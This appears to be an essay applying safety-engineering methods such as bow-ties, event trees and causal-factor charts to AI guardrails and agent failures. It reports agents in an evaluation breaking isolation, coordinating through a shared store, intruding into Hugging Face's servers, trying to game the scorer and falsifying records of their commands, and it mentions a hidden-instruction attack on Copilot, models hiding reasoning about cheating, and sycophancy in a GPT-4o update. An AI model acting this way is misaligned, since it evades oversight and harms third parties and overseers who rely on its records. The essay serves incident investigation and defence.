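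A barrier must be auditable, which means there is a way to check that it works and a standard for how well it should work. An engineer can test a relief valve by raising the pressure until it opens. A company can find a classifier's false refusals by reviewing the replies it blocked, but the dangerous replies it missed are mixed in with all the unflagged ones. If one reply in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those, reviewers have to read about two million unflagged replies to find one miss. Developers therefore estimate miss rates from harmful examples that they collect or write themselves.

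### A bow-tie for dangerous medical advice

In the following hypothetical bow-tie, the hazard is an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and the top event is "the assistant shows a user a dose that is dangerous for the patient".

| Threat | Preventive barriers |
|---|---|
| The model gets a dose wrong | Dose checker, output classifier |
| The model copies a dose from an outdated leaflet | Dose checker, output classifier |
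| The patient is a child and the model gives an adult dose | Age gate, output classifier |

The dose checker is a conventional program that withholds any reply with a dose above the adult maximum in its table. The age gate withholds all doses until it has the patient's age.

The consequence on the other side of the top event is that the patient takes the dose and is poisoned. One mitigating barrier is a delayed check, in which a larger model re-examines every reply about doses within ten minutes and sends a correction if necessary. Another is the pharmacist, who asks who the medicine is for before selling it. The advice to "ask your doctor" at the end of each reply is not a barrier because it detects nothing.

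| Barrier | Degradation factor | Degradation control |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | An engineer raises the threshold to reduce refusals | Measure the miss rate again before any change |
| Output classifier | Users write in a language that is rare in its training data | Test it in every language the assistant supports |
| Dose checker | The table goes out of date | A pharmacist updates it every month |
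| Delayed check | Checks queue up at busy times | An alarm sounds when a check takes over ten minutes |

The engineer's change appears beside the classifier because CCPS tells analysts to ask which barrier a human error would defeat, instead of listing "human error" as a threat, as many diagrams do.

### Two layers and their joint miss rate

Suppose the dose checker misses 10 per cent of wrong doses and the classifier misses 5 per cent. If they fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. With 100 wrong doses a month, one would reach a user every two months on average.

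Without independence, the guarantee is much weaker. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed architecture for guardrails, gives the general bound:

P(all layers miss) ≤ the lowest miss rate of any single layer

The joint miss rate cannot exceed 5 per cent, because the classifier misses every answer that both layers miss. It reaches 5 per cent if the dose checker misses everything that the classifier misses. The same two test results are therefore compatible with one dangerous answer every two months or with five a month.

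Eslamimehr also gives a bound for a shared cause with probability γ that may disable every layer, when the layers otherwise fail independently:

P(all layers miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the separate miss rates)

If misspelt medicine names defeat both layers and occur in 1 per cent of dangerous answers, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1.5 per cent. As with redundant networks, the shared cause sets a lower limit, so a company can't guarantee less than 1 per cent without first dealing with the misspellings.

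Both bounds assume that each layer can block an answer alone, which isn't true of some two-stage guardrails. In Anthropic's newer system, a lightweight probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. This keeps compute use and false refusals low, but a harmful exchange gets through if *either* stage misses it.

Suppose the first stage misses 2 per cent of harmful exchanges and flags 4 per cent of harmless ones, the second stage misses 5 per cent and flags 2 per cent, and their errors are independent.

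| Arrangement | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges refused |
|---|---|---|
| Either stage can block | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Both stages must flag | 6.9% | 0.08% |

An analyst should draw the second arrangement as one barrier. Drawing it as two and multiplying their miss rates would give a combined miss rate of 0.1 per cent, about a seventieth of the true rate.

### Published miss and refusal rates

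Developers publish more informative figures for refusals than for misses. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and on 7 August 2026 it announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content, but it gives no miss rate.

In July, Eslamimehr published an independent comparison of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He sent each model 84 cases, some of them harmless, and received 794 responses, of which automated judges managed to rate only 375. Harmful compliance was low, and the models differed mainly in how useful they were on harmless requests. The results are for whole models, so they don't measure the miss rate of a separate guardrail. Eslamimehr also warns that they are not an upper bound, because each prompt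 got one answer and no person checked the ratings. A model could answer 84 harmful prompts without a failure and still have a true failure rate of 3.5 per cent.

Users can report a false refusal only if they notice it. In June, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make visible the safeguards that Fable 5 applies to requests about developing advanced language models. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

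The most detailed figures come from the classifier system that Anthropic presented in January 2026. It refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent for the previous system.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts attacking the newer system and found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 per thousand queries. That is the rate of vulnerabilities found, not a miss rate, because people could use one vulnerability for many harmful requests.

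The predecessor's figures are closer to a probability of failure on demand. The classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. A demand on the classifiers is an attack that the model's own training does not stop, so their failure probability on those attacks was 4.4 / 86, or about 5.1 per cent. Multiplying 86 per cent by 4.4 per cent would count the effect of the model's training twice, because the 4.4 per cent already includes it.

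### The threshold

A company can reduce refusals by raising the score at which the classifier blocks a reply, but the classifier then misses more dangerous replies. The table uses invented figures for the medical assistant, with 100 dangerous replies and a million harmless ones.

| Threshold | Dangerous replies missed | Harmless replies refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 2,000 |
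| 0.70 | 12 | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 spares 1,500 users a refusal and lets through seven additional dangerous replies, about one for every 214 refusals avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a refusal does, and a refused user may have needed urgent advice.

Retraining can improve both columns at once if the new classifier is better at separating dangerous replies from harmless ones. Anthropic attributes the change in Fable 5 to rewritten rules and new training data. But without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 per cent came from better separation and how much, if any, came from accepting more misses.

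### Users who adapt

People adapt to guardrails, whereas a pump does not behave differently when an engineer installs a relief valve. *Constitutional Classifiers++* observes that adversaries typically develop new attacks on defences that used to work. The test set contains only attacks that somebody had already thought of. If one person shares a request that gets through, the miss rate rises as others use it, even though nobody has changed the classifier. The 5.1 per cent therefore applies only to one collection of attacks, and an analyst should not enter it in a bow-tie as the failure probability for next year's attacks.

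Well-meaning users adapt as well. A parent who gets a refusal will probably reword the question. If the classifier had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a dangerous reply to each wording, four wordings would give a 19 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A test that scores each question once doesn't measure this cumulative risk.

Engineers rate a roadside guardrail by whether it stops a vehicle of a stated weight at a stated speed and angle, and future cars will obey the same physics. Nobody has an equivalent scale for the requests that a language model will receive. University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of guardrails by safety engineers, raises the question of whether the concept is over-simplistic. Testing still helps, because 1,700 hours of largely unsuccessful attacks show that the system is hard to defeat. However, this measures the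 effort an attacker needs, which cannot be multiplied by the frequency of a threat.

### Layers that fail under the same conditions

Companies also rely on training to make a model behave well. In a bow-tie, training lowers the frequency of the threats. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether different techniques for making models behave well would fail together.

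They judge seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. For example, a model might pretend during training to share its developers' aims, or checking an answer might be no easier than producing it. Three techniques are easy to add to current models: training on people's ratings of answers, training on another AI system's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven are vulnerable if models generalise from their training in dangerous ways.

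Dung and Mai's analysis, which they call exploratory, consists of judgements rather than measurements, and their summary table does not always match their text. For example, the table marks deception and collusion as not being problems for a technique in which a person divides tasks among AI systems, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion, so counting shared conditions does not measure how correlated their failures are.

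The analysis still gives a reason to choose layers that fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai would often prefer a less reliable technique of this kind to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. They suggest combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with changes to a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty. In their table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

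A second layer can still help when its misses depend on the first layer's. If it can block an answer by itself, it never raises the joint miss rate, and in the example of the misspelt names it lowered the bound from 5 to about 1.5 per cent. It also causes additional refusals. It is a mistake, however, to assume the lower miss rate that independent layers would give without evidence that the layers are independent. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) include the bow-tie among the tools they adapt to AI, and observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

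### Barrier analysis after an incident

A checklist in older US Department of Energy guidance, *Appendix F Barrier Analysis*, has questions on whether barriers existed, performed their functions, and were adequately designed and maintained. Almost every question ends with "Why?" For a guardrail, four questions cover most of the checklist: was it present, was it called on, did it work, and if not, why not?

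Suppose a father asks the medical assistant how much fever medicine to give his two-year-old daughter. The assistant refuses without giving a reason. He asks again without mentioning her age and gets an adult dose. The girl ends up in hospital but recovers.

| Barrier | Present? | Called on? | Worked? | Why not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gate | Yes | Yes | No | It took the father's age from his account |
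| Output classifier, first reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Output classifier, second reply | Yes | Yes | No | "The filter missed it" |
| Delayed check | No | | | The company switched it off in March |
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | | The family had the medicine at home |

The classifier has two rows because there were two demands on it. Recording only the second would hide that the classifier had detected the danger a minute earlier. The pharmacist's row is not evidence of how well pharmacists catch such errors, because no pharmacist was consulted.

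The entry "The filter missed it" adds no information to the "No" in the column beside it. It could mean that the reply never reached the classifier, the check timed out, the score fell just below the threshold, or the training data didn't include that kind of harm. Each has a different cause, and the investigator can usually tell them apart using the log and a replay.

According to the log, the classifier scored the second reply 0.62, below the threshold of 0.70. The change record shows that an engineer had raised the threshold from 0.60 in May after complaints about refusals. The investigator also finds that the classifier received only the latest question and reply. When she replays the whole conversation through the same version, the score rises to 0.93. The classifier would have blocked the dose with either the old threshold or the full conversation. It could detect the danger, so a gap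 in its training data does not explain the miss.

She then finds that nobody had followed the degradation control for the threshold, which required a new measurement of the miss rate before any change. In March, the company had limited the classifier to the latest exchange and switched off the delayed check in the same round of cost cuts. One management decision had therefore weakened a barrier on each side of the top event, although the diagram showed the two barriers as independent. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns of this kind of dependence in chemical plants.

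The Department of Energy's checklist also includes the question of whether any barrier made the outcome worse. The first refusal may have done so here, because it gave the father no reason or safe alternative, and he responded by removing the one detail that would have protected his daughter.

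## Event trees and causal-factor charts for AI agent failures

The medical assistant gave two replies, so a table with one row for each demand on a barrier covered the whole incident. An AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results, can leave a log of several hundred steps, and the failure may have started at any of them. Two classical tools deal with long sequences of events. An event tree assigns a probability to each possible sequence, and an events-and-causal-factors chart describes the sequence that occurred.

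### What an event tree needs

An event tree starts from one initiating event and follows a fixed order of branch points, each with a probability. This suits a chemical plant, whose designers settle the order. The method can also work for AI if the analyst chooses the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm it does when it does so. If criminals attempt an AI-assisted fraud 200 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected damage is $200,000 a year. A tree of this kind describes a whole class of attacks, so its order can stay fixed.

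A single agent's run is harder to fit into an event tree. Suppose a shop's agent has to refund a customer by looking up the order, checking the policy, sending the money and writing an email. The order system is down, so the agent searches old emails instead, a branch the tree doesn't include. It picks up the wrong order number there, which makes almost every later step wrong too. Then it notices a stranger's name on the order and starts again, which an event tree can't show because it has no loops. The initiating event is also debatable, since it could be the outage, the search, or the instructions, which did not mention outages.

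### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task:

P(success) = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The result depends on where the 0.99 comes from. If it is the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier ones were right, 61 per cent is correct whatever happens after the first error. But an engineer may have taken it from old logs in which one step in a hundred was wrong, an average of half an error per 50-step task. If those errors come in groups of five, because the first one misleads the agent, only one task in ten contains any error and 90 per cent succeed.

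Now add a repair branch. If the agent notices each error with probability r and corrects it at once, only the share 1 − r of errors does damage:

P(success) = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))⁵⁰

With r = 0.5, the agent completes 78 per cent of tasks. Agents may also correct a mistake many steps later. A tree with three outcomes at each of 50 steps has about 7 × 10²³ paths, so an analyst would use a Markov chain with two states, "on track" and "off track". At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability 0.01, and one that is off track returns with a fixed probability.

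| Chance of returning at each step | On track after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 20% | 95% |

These figures assume the agent can undo everything it did while off track. If it has sent money to a stranger, it may not be able to get the money back even if it notices the mistake. If one error in five is irreversible, the agent cannot complete more than 90 per cent of tasks, however well it repairs the other errors.

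### Charting what happened

An investigator who already has the log can chart what happened instead of mapping every possible path. In an events-and-causal-factors chart, she draws events in time order as rectangles and their conditions as ovals, using dashed outlines for anything she presumes but cannot prove. She then marks the *causal factors*, the events and conditions without which the accident would not have happened or would have been less severe.

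Causal-factor charts suit agents because agent logs are already in time order. Unexpected actions and repairs are drawn as rectangles, like any other event. Each agent, the software around the agents and the people supervising them can have separate rows. However, the chart doesn't give probabilities, and someone has to decide which of thousands of log entries to include.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

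In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The test was meant to isolate its agents from the internet and from one another, but some of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which analysed about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

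The chart below combines the two accounts.

| Date | Event | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a file | The task needed a file the agent could not reach |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes as a message board, and some forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents exchanging messages during ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Presumed: no clear rule on when such behaviour must stop a run |
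| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuild the store | Leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board's significance |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks; production safeguards were off; the main model had been trained to persist |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board | They still shared the store |
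| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials on the board | The credentials were exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join in | |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators | Cause unknown |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity, on OpenAI's own systems, leads staff to the connection, and they stop ExploitGym | Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July |

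The condition for 27 June is a presumption because OpenAI plans to introduce such a rule but does not state that it had none at the time.

OpenAI's resumption of its cyber evaluations on 7 July is a stronger candidate for a causal factor than the decision on 27 June, because the tasks were the same and agents could still communicate through the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the missed warnings first, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But OpenAI did pause some evaluations after the outage, so stopping the run on 27 June might only have brought that pause forward, unless somebody had also understood what the messages meant.

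OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. "Rare" is doubtful because, according to OpenAI's own chronology, agents with impossible tasks were already looking for workarounds in May and leaving notes for other agents.

The evidence on impossible tasks is strong but indirect. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But unsolved tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. An investigator could separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of longer working time by rerunning the test without the unsolved tasks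 and holding working time constant. However, OpenAI has restricted access to the main model, which powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

The missing safeguards are another causal factor. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. The attack would not necessarily have been 100 times smaller with these safeguards, because one agent was enough to start it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and a hundredfold reduction applied to each of them separately would still leave 12.

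An event tree for one agent would not have shown this dependence, in which a message from one agent changed the odds that hundreds of others would join the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined, which is 3.5 per cent if there were 20,000. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined.

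### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts differ most on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to get the correct answer to any task, but they wrote that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

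Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' reasons by having a language model tag the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. These figures barely help decide between the two explanations. The researchers also had no time to check the tags carefully, and the model they used for their analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The projects that agents organised on the board are better evidence, since most of that work before the break-in went into deceiving the scorer.

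The condition to attach to the chart depends on why the agents broke in. If they wanted solutions, the condition is that solutions might be online. If they wanted to understand the scorer, it is their mistaken expectation about the scorer. OpenAI could have corrected that expectation in the instructions, which might have removed a reason for the break-in but would also have told agents that improper answers would pass.

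The accounts also differ on how far to trust the records. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they found were small tests, but they cannot rule out subtler cases. An investigator should therefore confirm important events from a second source, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

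Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's developers that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, but OpenAI's models had solved all but 22 per cent at least once. Both figures can be right if some of the recorded solutions used a vulnerability other than the intended one, since OpenAI's scoring did not check which vulnerability was used.

Even the time of the first message is uncertain. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board's first message to about 23:00. They also say the agent that posted it had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could write to the store, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as a message.

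Wijk and colleagues could examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, and OpenAI's safeguards and response were out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the entries about May, the alert of 27 June and the leaders' lack of awareness. But only the outside investigation explains why the attack faded. A chart that left out the mass stop on 12 July would overstate the effect of Hugging Face's lockout.

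### System, context and cognition

A causal-factor chart shows which conditions were present but does not help an investigator decide which ones to look for. Ezell and colleagues provide a list of factors for agents, adapted from methods for analysing human error in aviation and other fields. They divide the factors into three groups and link each group to the records an investigator needs.

| Group | What it covers | Records that help identify it |
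|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information the agent receives | User requests, web pages and other outside text, tool versions, permissions and errors |
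| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | Written reasoning, actions and outputs, with times |

The records in the last row help with all three groups. No record is specific to cognitive errors, so an investigator has to infer them. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people do.

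Ezell and colleagues give the example of an attack that researchers found in 2025, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's request, which would be an error of understanding. Or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which, because Microsoft had not published Copilot's reasoning or logs.

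The Hugging Face records show more of the causal factors. The impossible tasks and the message board were contextual factors. Training was a system factor. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing equipment outside their task, and that this probing became more frequent during one of the main model's training runs. The agents' mistaken expectation about the scorer was an error of understanding. Joining the attack was a decision-making error, since many agents wrote that it was out of scope but joined anyway.

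Investigators can make these distinctions only if somebody has kept logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period, and note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If OpenAI had kept its internal logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the first note, from 12 May, weeks before it made the connection on 20 July.

### Finding the decisive step automatically

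Researchers are trying to automate the search for the step at which a run went wrong. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a step as a *decisive error* if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have made the run succeed. Several steps may meet this condition, and by convention the earliest is the right answer.

Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs by teams of agents. For each failure, it contains the task, the agents' whole exchange, the correct answer, and a label naming the agent and step at fault (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026). When Zhang and colleagues introduced the collection, their best method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, but none of their methods found the exact step in more than 14.2 per cent.

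Hindsight can bias labels that people assign after the event, so newer collections contain failures created on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its developers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept those that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. But a program that finds inserted errors may do worse on natural failures, which can build up from several small mistakes. Another collection, Aegis-Bench, has 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 runs, or about 2.6 per run, so one label per run would not be enough.

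Scores also depend on what counts as correct. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports accuracy both for the exact step and for any step within a fixed distance of the labelled one. In a run of 50 steps, a random guess has a 2 per cent chance of being exactly right and about a 21 per cent chance of falling within five steps of the labelled one.

Disagreement among the people who assign the labels also limits the score. Suppose half of all engineers would blame step 12 of a run, 30 per cent step 20 and 20 per cent step 31. Two engineers chosen at random would agree only 38 per cent of the time. If the label comes from one engineer, even the best program will match it in only half of such cases.

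*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the near-random results on Who&When to this single-answer format. It argues that most failures have several valid explanations and recommends collecting them from repeated runs of different models. This is sensible for debugging, but higher scores on a test that accepts several answers are weaker evidence of skill, because a random guess is three times as likely to be right if three steps count as correct.

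### Is there one decisive step?

Some failures have a single decisive step. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 30 and made no earlier mistake, correcting step 30 saves the task. In many other failures, the earliest decisive step is a poor guide to what needs fixing. Suppose an agent copies a wrong exchange rate at step 4, skips a check at step 9 and sends an invoice at step 15. Correcting any of the three steps would have prevented the wrong invoice, and an analyst following the convention would pick step 4 because it is the earliest. But a company can't prevent every copying mistake, so it would probably do better to require the check.

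Perhaps no single agent took a decisive step in the break-in at Hugging Face. The most obvious candidate is the message that started the main board, but Wijk and colleagues found that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, so the agents might have gathered there if that message had never been sent. The removal test fails here for the same reason as in the forklift example when both pairs of faults occurred. The conditions that all the agents shared explain the break-in better than any one agent's step does.

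Chance complicates the definition too, as it did for the language model that missed the pallet in only some replays. If an agent succeeds in 40 per cent of reruns from step 12 with the step unchanged and in 45 per cent with it corrected, the step hardly mattered. But a single corrected rerun could easily have succeeded and made the step look decisive.

### Written reasoning as a cause

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always match the process that produces an action, and cite evidence that models penalised for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide it. If an agent writes "this is out of scope, but it will help the others" just before a forbidden action, an investigator who charts that sentence as the cause may therefore be wrong.

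There is some reason to trust the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face incident, though it could still be inaccurate. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

The chart uses solid outlines for what the investigator knows and dashed outlines for what she infers. If the agent wrote a sentence giving its reason for an action, she charts the writing of that sentence, with its time, as an event with a solid outline. She uses a dashed outline for the presumption that the agent acted for that reason.

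She can also test the presumption, because the sentence becomes part of the input to every later step. Suppose an agent writes "the approval rule does not apply here" and then pays an invoice. She reruns the agent from that point 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. If it pays 90 times with the sentence and 88 times without it, the sentence made little difference. If it pays 90 times with the sentence and 15 times without it, she can mark the sentence as a causal factor and look for what led the agent to write it.

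Such a test requires the original model, and explaining why the model tends to write such sentences may require its training data. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to have access to both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's researchers had neither for the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so the motives in their account remain unconfirmed and keep a dashed outline on the chart.

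## Five whys chains that end at "the model learned it"

A causal-factor chart can show how an AI agent's sentence led to a forbidden payment, but not why the model tends to write such sentences. The quickest way to look further back is to keep asking why. An investigator who does this for a worn pump can arrive at a repair in an afternoon, but for a trained network she usually arrives at "the model learned it" and seems to have nothing further to ask.

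### Answers that somebody can look at

According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, Taiichi Ohno used his example of the stopped machine from the 1950s on because his workshop kept making repairs that dealt only with the first cause. Each of his answers describes something a mechanic can inspect. The checks in the last column are not Ohno's.

| Question | Ohno's answer | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
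| Why did the machine stop? | An overload blew the fuse | Take out the fuse |
| Why was there an overload? | The bearing had too little oil | Open the bearing |
| Why did it have too little oil? | The pump drew too little | Measure the flow |
| Why did the pump draw too little? | Its shaft was worn | Compare it with a new shaft |
| Why was the shaft worn? | There was no strainer, and metal scrap got in | Look for scrap at the intake |

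Teruyuki Minoura, a Toyota executive who worked under Ohno, thought direct observation was essential. Paradies (2007), in *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys*, quotes his complaint that people rely on deduction instead. They "reel off five causes as quick as a flash", then five more for each of those, until nobody can tell which ones matter.

The number five has no special meaning. Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026) counts seven steps in Ohno's chain, because two of his answers each contain two events. It also argues that Ohno stopped too early, since he didn't ask why there was no strainer. It extends a version from Toyota's website, in which a robot's pump has no filter. A worker had taken the filter for another robot because the stockroom had run out, and it had run out because the stock level that triggered a new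 order was too low. Raising that level helps all the robots, not just the one that would get a new filter.

### Where the questions run out

Suppose that a driverless forklift, similar to the one in the fault-tree example, hits a pallet wrapped in black film. The investigator asks:

1. Why did the forklift hit the pallet? It did not brake in time.
2. Why not? Its classifier had labelled the pallet as a shadow.
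3. Why did it do that? For this image, the network's weights gave "shadow" a higher score than "pallet".
4. Why did they? The model learned it.

She can confirm the second and third answers by replaying the image. The fourth is also true, but it would be just as true if the classifier had mistaken a person for a pallet, or had recognised the pallet correctly. Because it applies to every output of every trained network, it can't explain why this output was wrong. The only repair that follows from it is to retrain the network, with no indication of what to change.

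"The model learned it" can end an inquiry as conveniently as "human error". In O'Reilly's *The infinite hows*, the software engineer John Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson on why accident reports so often blame the operator. One practical reason is that it is difficult to trace causes backwards "through" a human. It is also difficult to trace them through a neural network.

### Three questions to ask instead

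The forklift hit the pallet because training produced the classifier's mistake, testing missed it, and the forklift relied on the classifier. All three were necessary for the collision, so the investigator can draw them under an AND gate and keep asking why each one happened.

Why did the data or the training objective favour this behaviour? Suppose the training images contain 10,000 dark patches on the floor, of which 9,980 are shadows and 20 are pallets in black film. A network that classifies every dark patch as a shadow is right 99.8 per cent of the time. If training penalises all errors equally, learning to tell the two apart removes only 20 errors. The engineers could penalise a missed pallet 500 times as much as a false alarm. But a network that still couldn't tell them apart would then get a slightly lower total penalty by classifying every patch as a pallet (9,980 instead of 10,000),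 and the forklift would stop at every shadow. More images of black film look like the better remedy.

Why did testing not reveal the mistake? If the test images have the same proportions, 1,000 dark patches include two pallets in black film, and missing both lowers the accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A separate test on 60 such pallets would have exposed the problem. If the network had detected all 60, the test would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of such pallets.

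Why did the system depend on that output? Suppose this forklift has an ultrasonic sensor that detects the pallet from 1.5 metres away. At 2 m/s, with the reaction time and braking of the earlier example, the forklift needs three metres to stop, so only the classifier could have prevented the collision. At 1.3 m/s it needs just under 1.5 metres, so a lower speed limit would have prevented this collision without any change to the classifier.

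The investigator can now ask why all the images came from warehouses that use clear film, why nobody put black film on the list of test conditions, and who chose the speed. The chain has become a tree with three branches, one for each question. A fishbone diagram would sort the same answers into categories but would not show that the collision required all three branches.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

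On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and explained the failure twice in one week.

The shorter explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a single cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This goes one step beyond "the model learned it". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, answers all three questions. The blogger Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", likened the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

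OpenAI explains that during training the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable replies.

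The new model did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the evaluations required before a release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but their concern was its tone and style, and they did not identify flattery as the problem. The company released the model because the users in the trial liked it.

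The trial was a weak check because its measures of success include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used, though the company does not spell this out. Training a model to please raters should improve its score in such a trial whether its replies become more useful or only more flattering. The training signal and the test therefore shared a weakness, as two detectors trained on the same faulty labels would.

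The first account mentions 500 million weekly users and a single default personality, which helps explain why so much depended on this model. The rollout took two days. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. An opt-in trial with more users, which OpenAI now plans for some releases, might have exposed the flattery before it reached everyone else.

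### Which answers to admit

An investigator needs a rule for deciding which of these answers to accept as causes. A workable rule is to treat each answer as a hypothesis until someone has shown that changing the thing it names would have changed the outcome. They can show this by *ablation* (removing one ingredient and running or training the system again), by retraining with the ingredient corrected, or by comparing cases that differ in little else.

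| Answer in the GPT-4o case | Evidence that OpenAI gives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The update as a whole increased flattery | The previous version was more balanced | Supported by comparison |
| The changes weakened the main reward signal | "Early assessment" and "we believe", with no ablation reported | Inferred |
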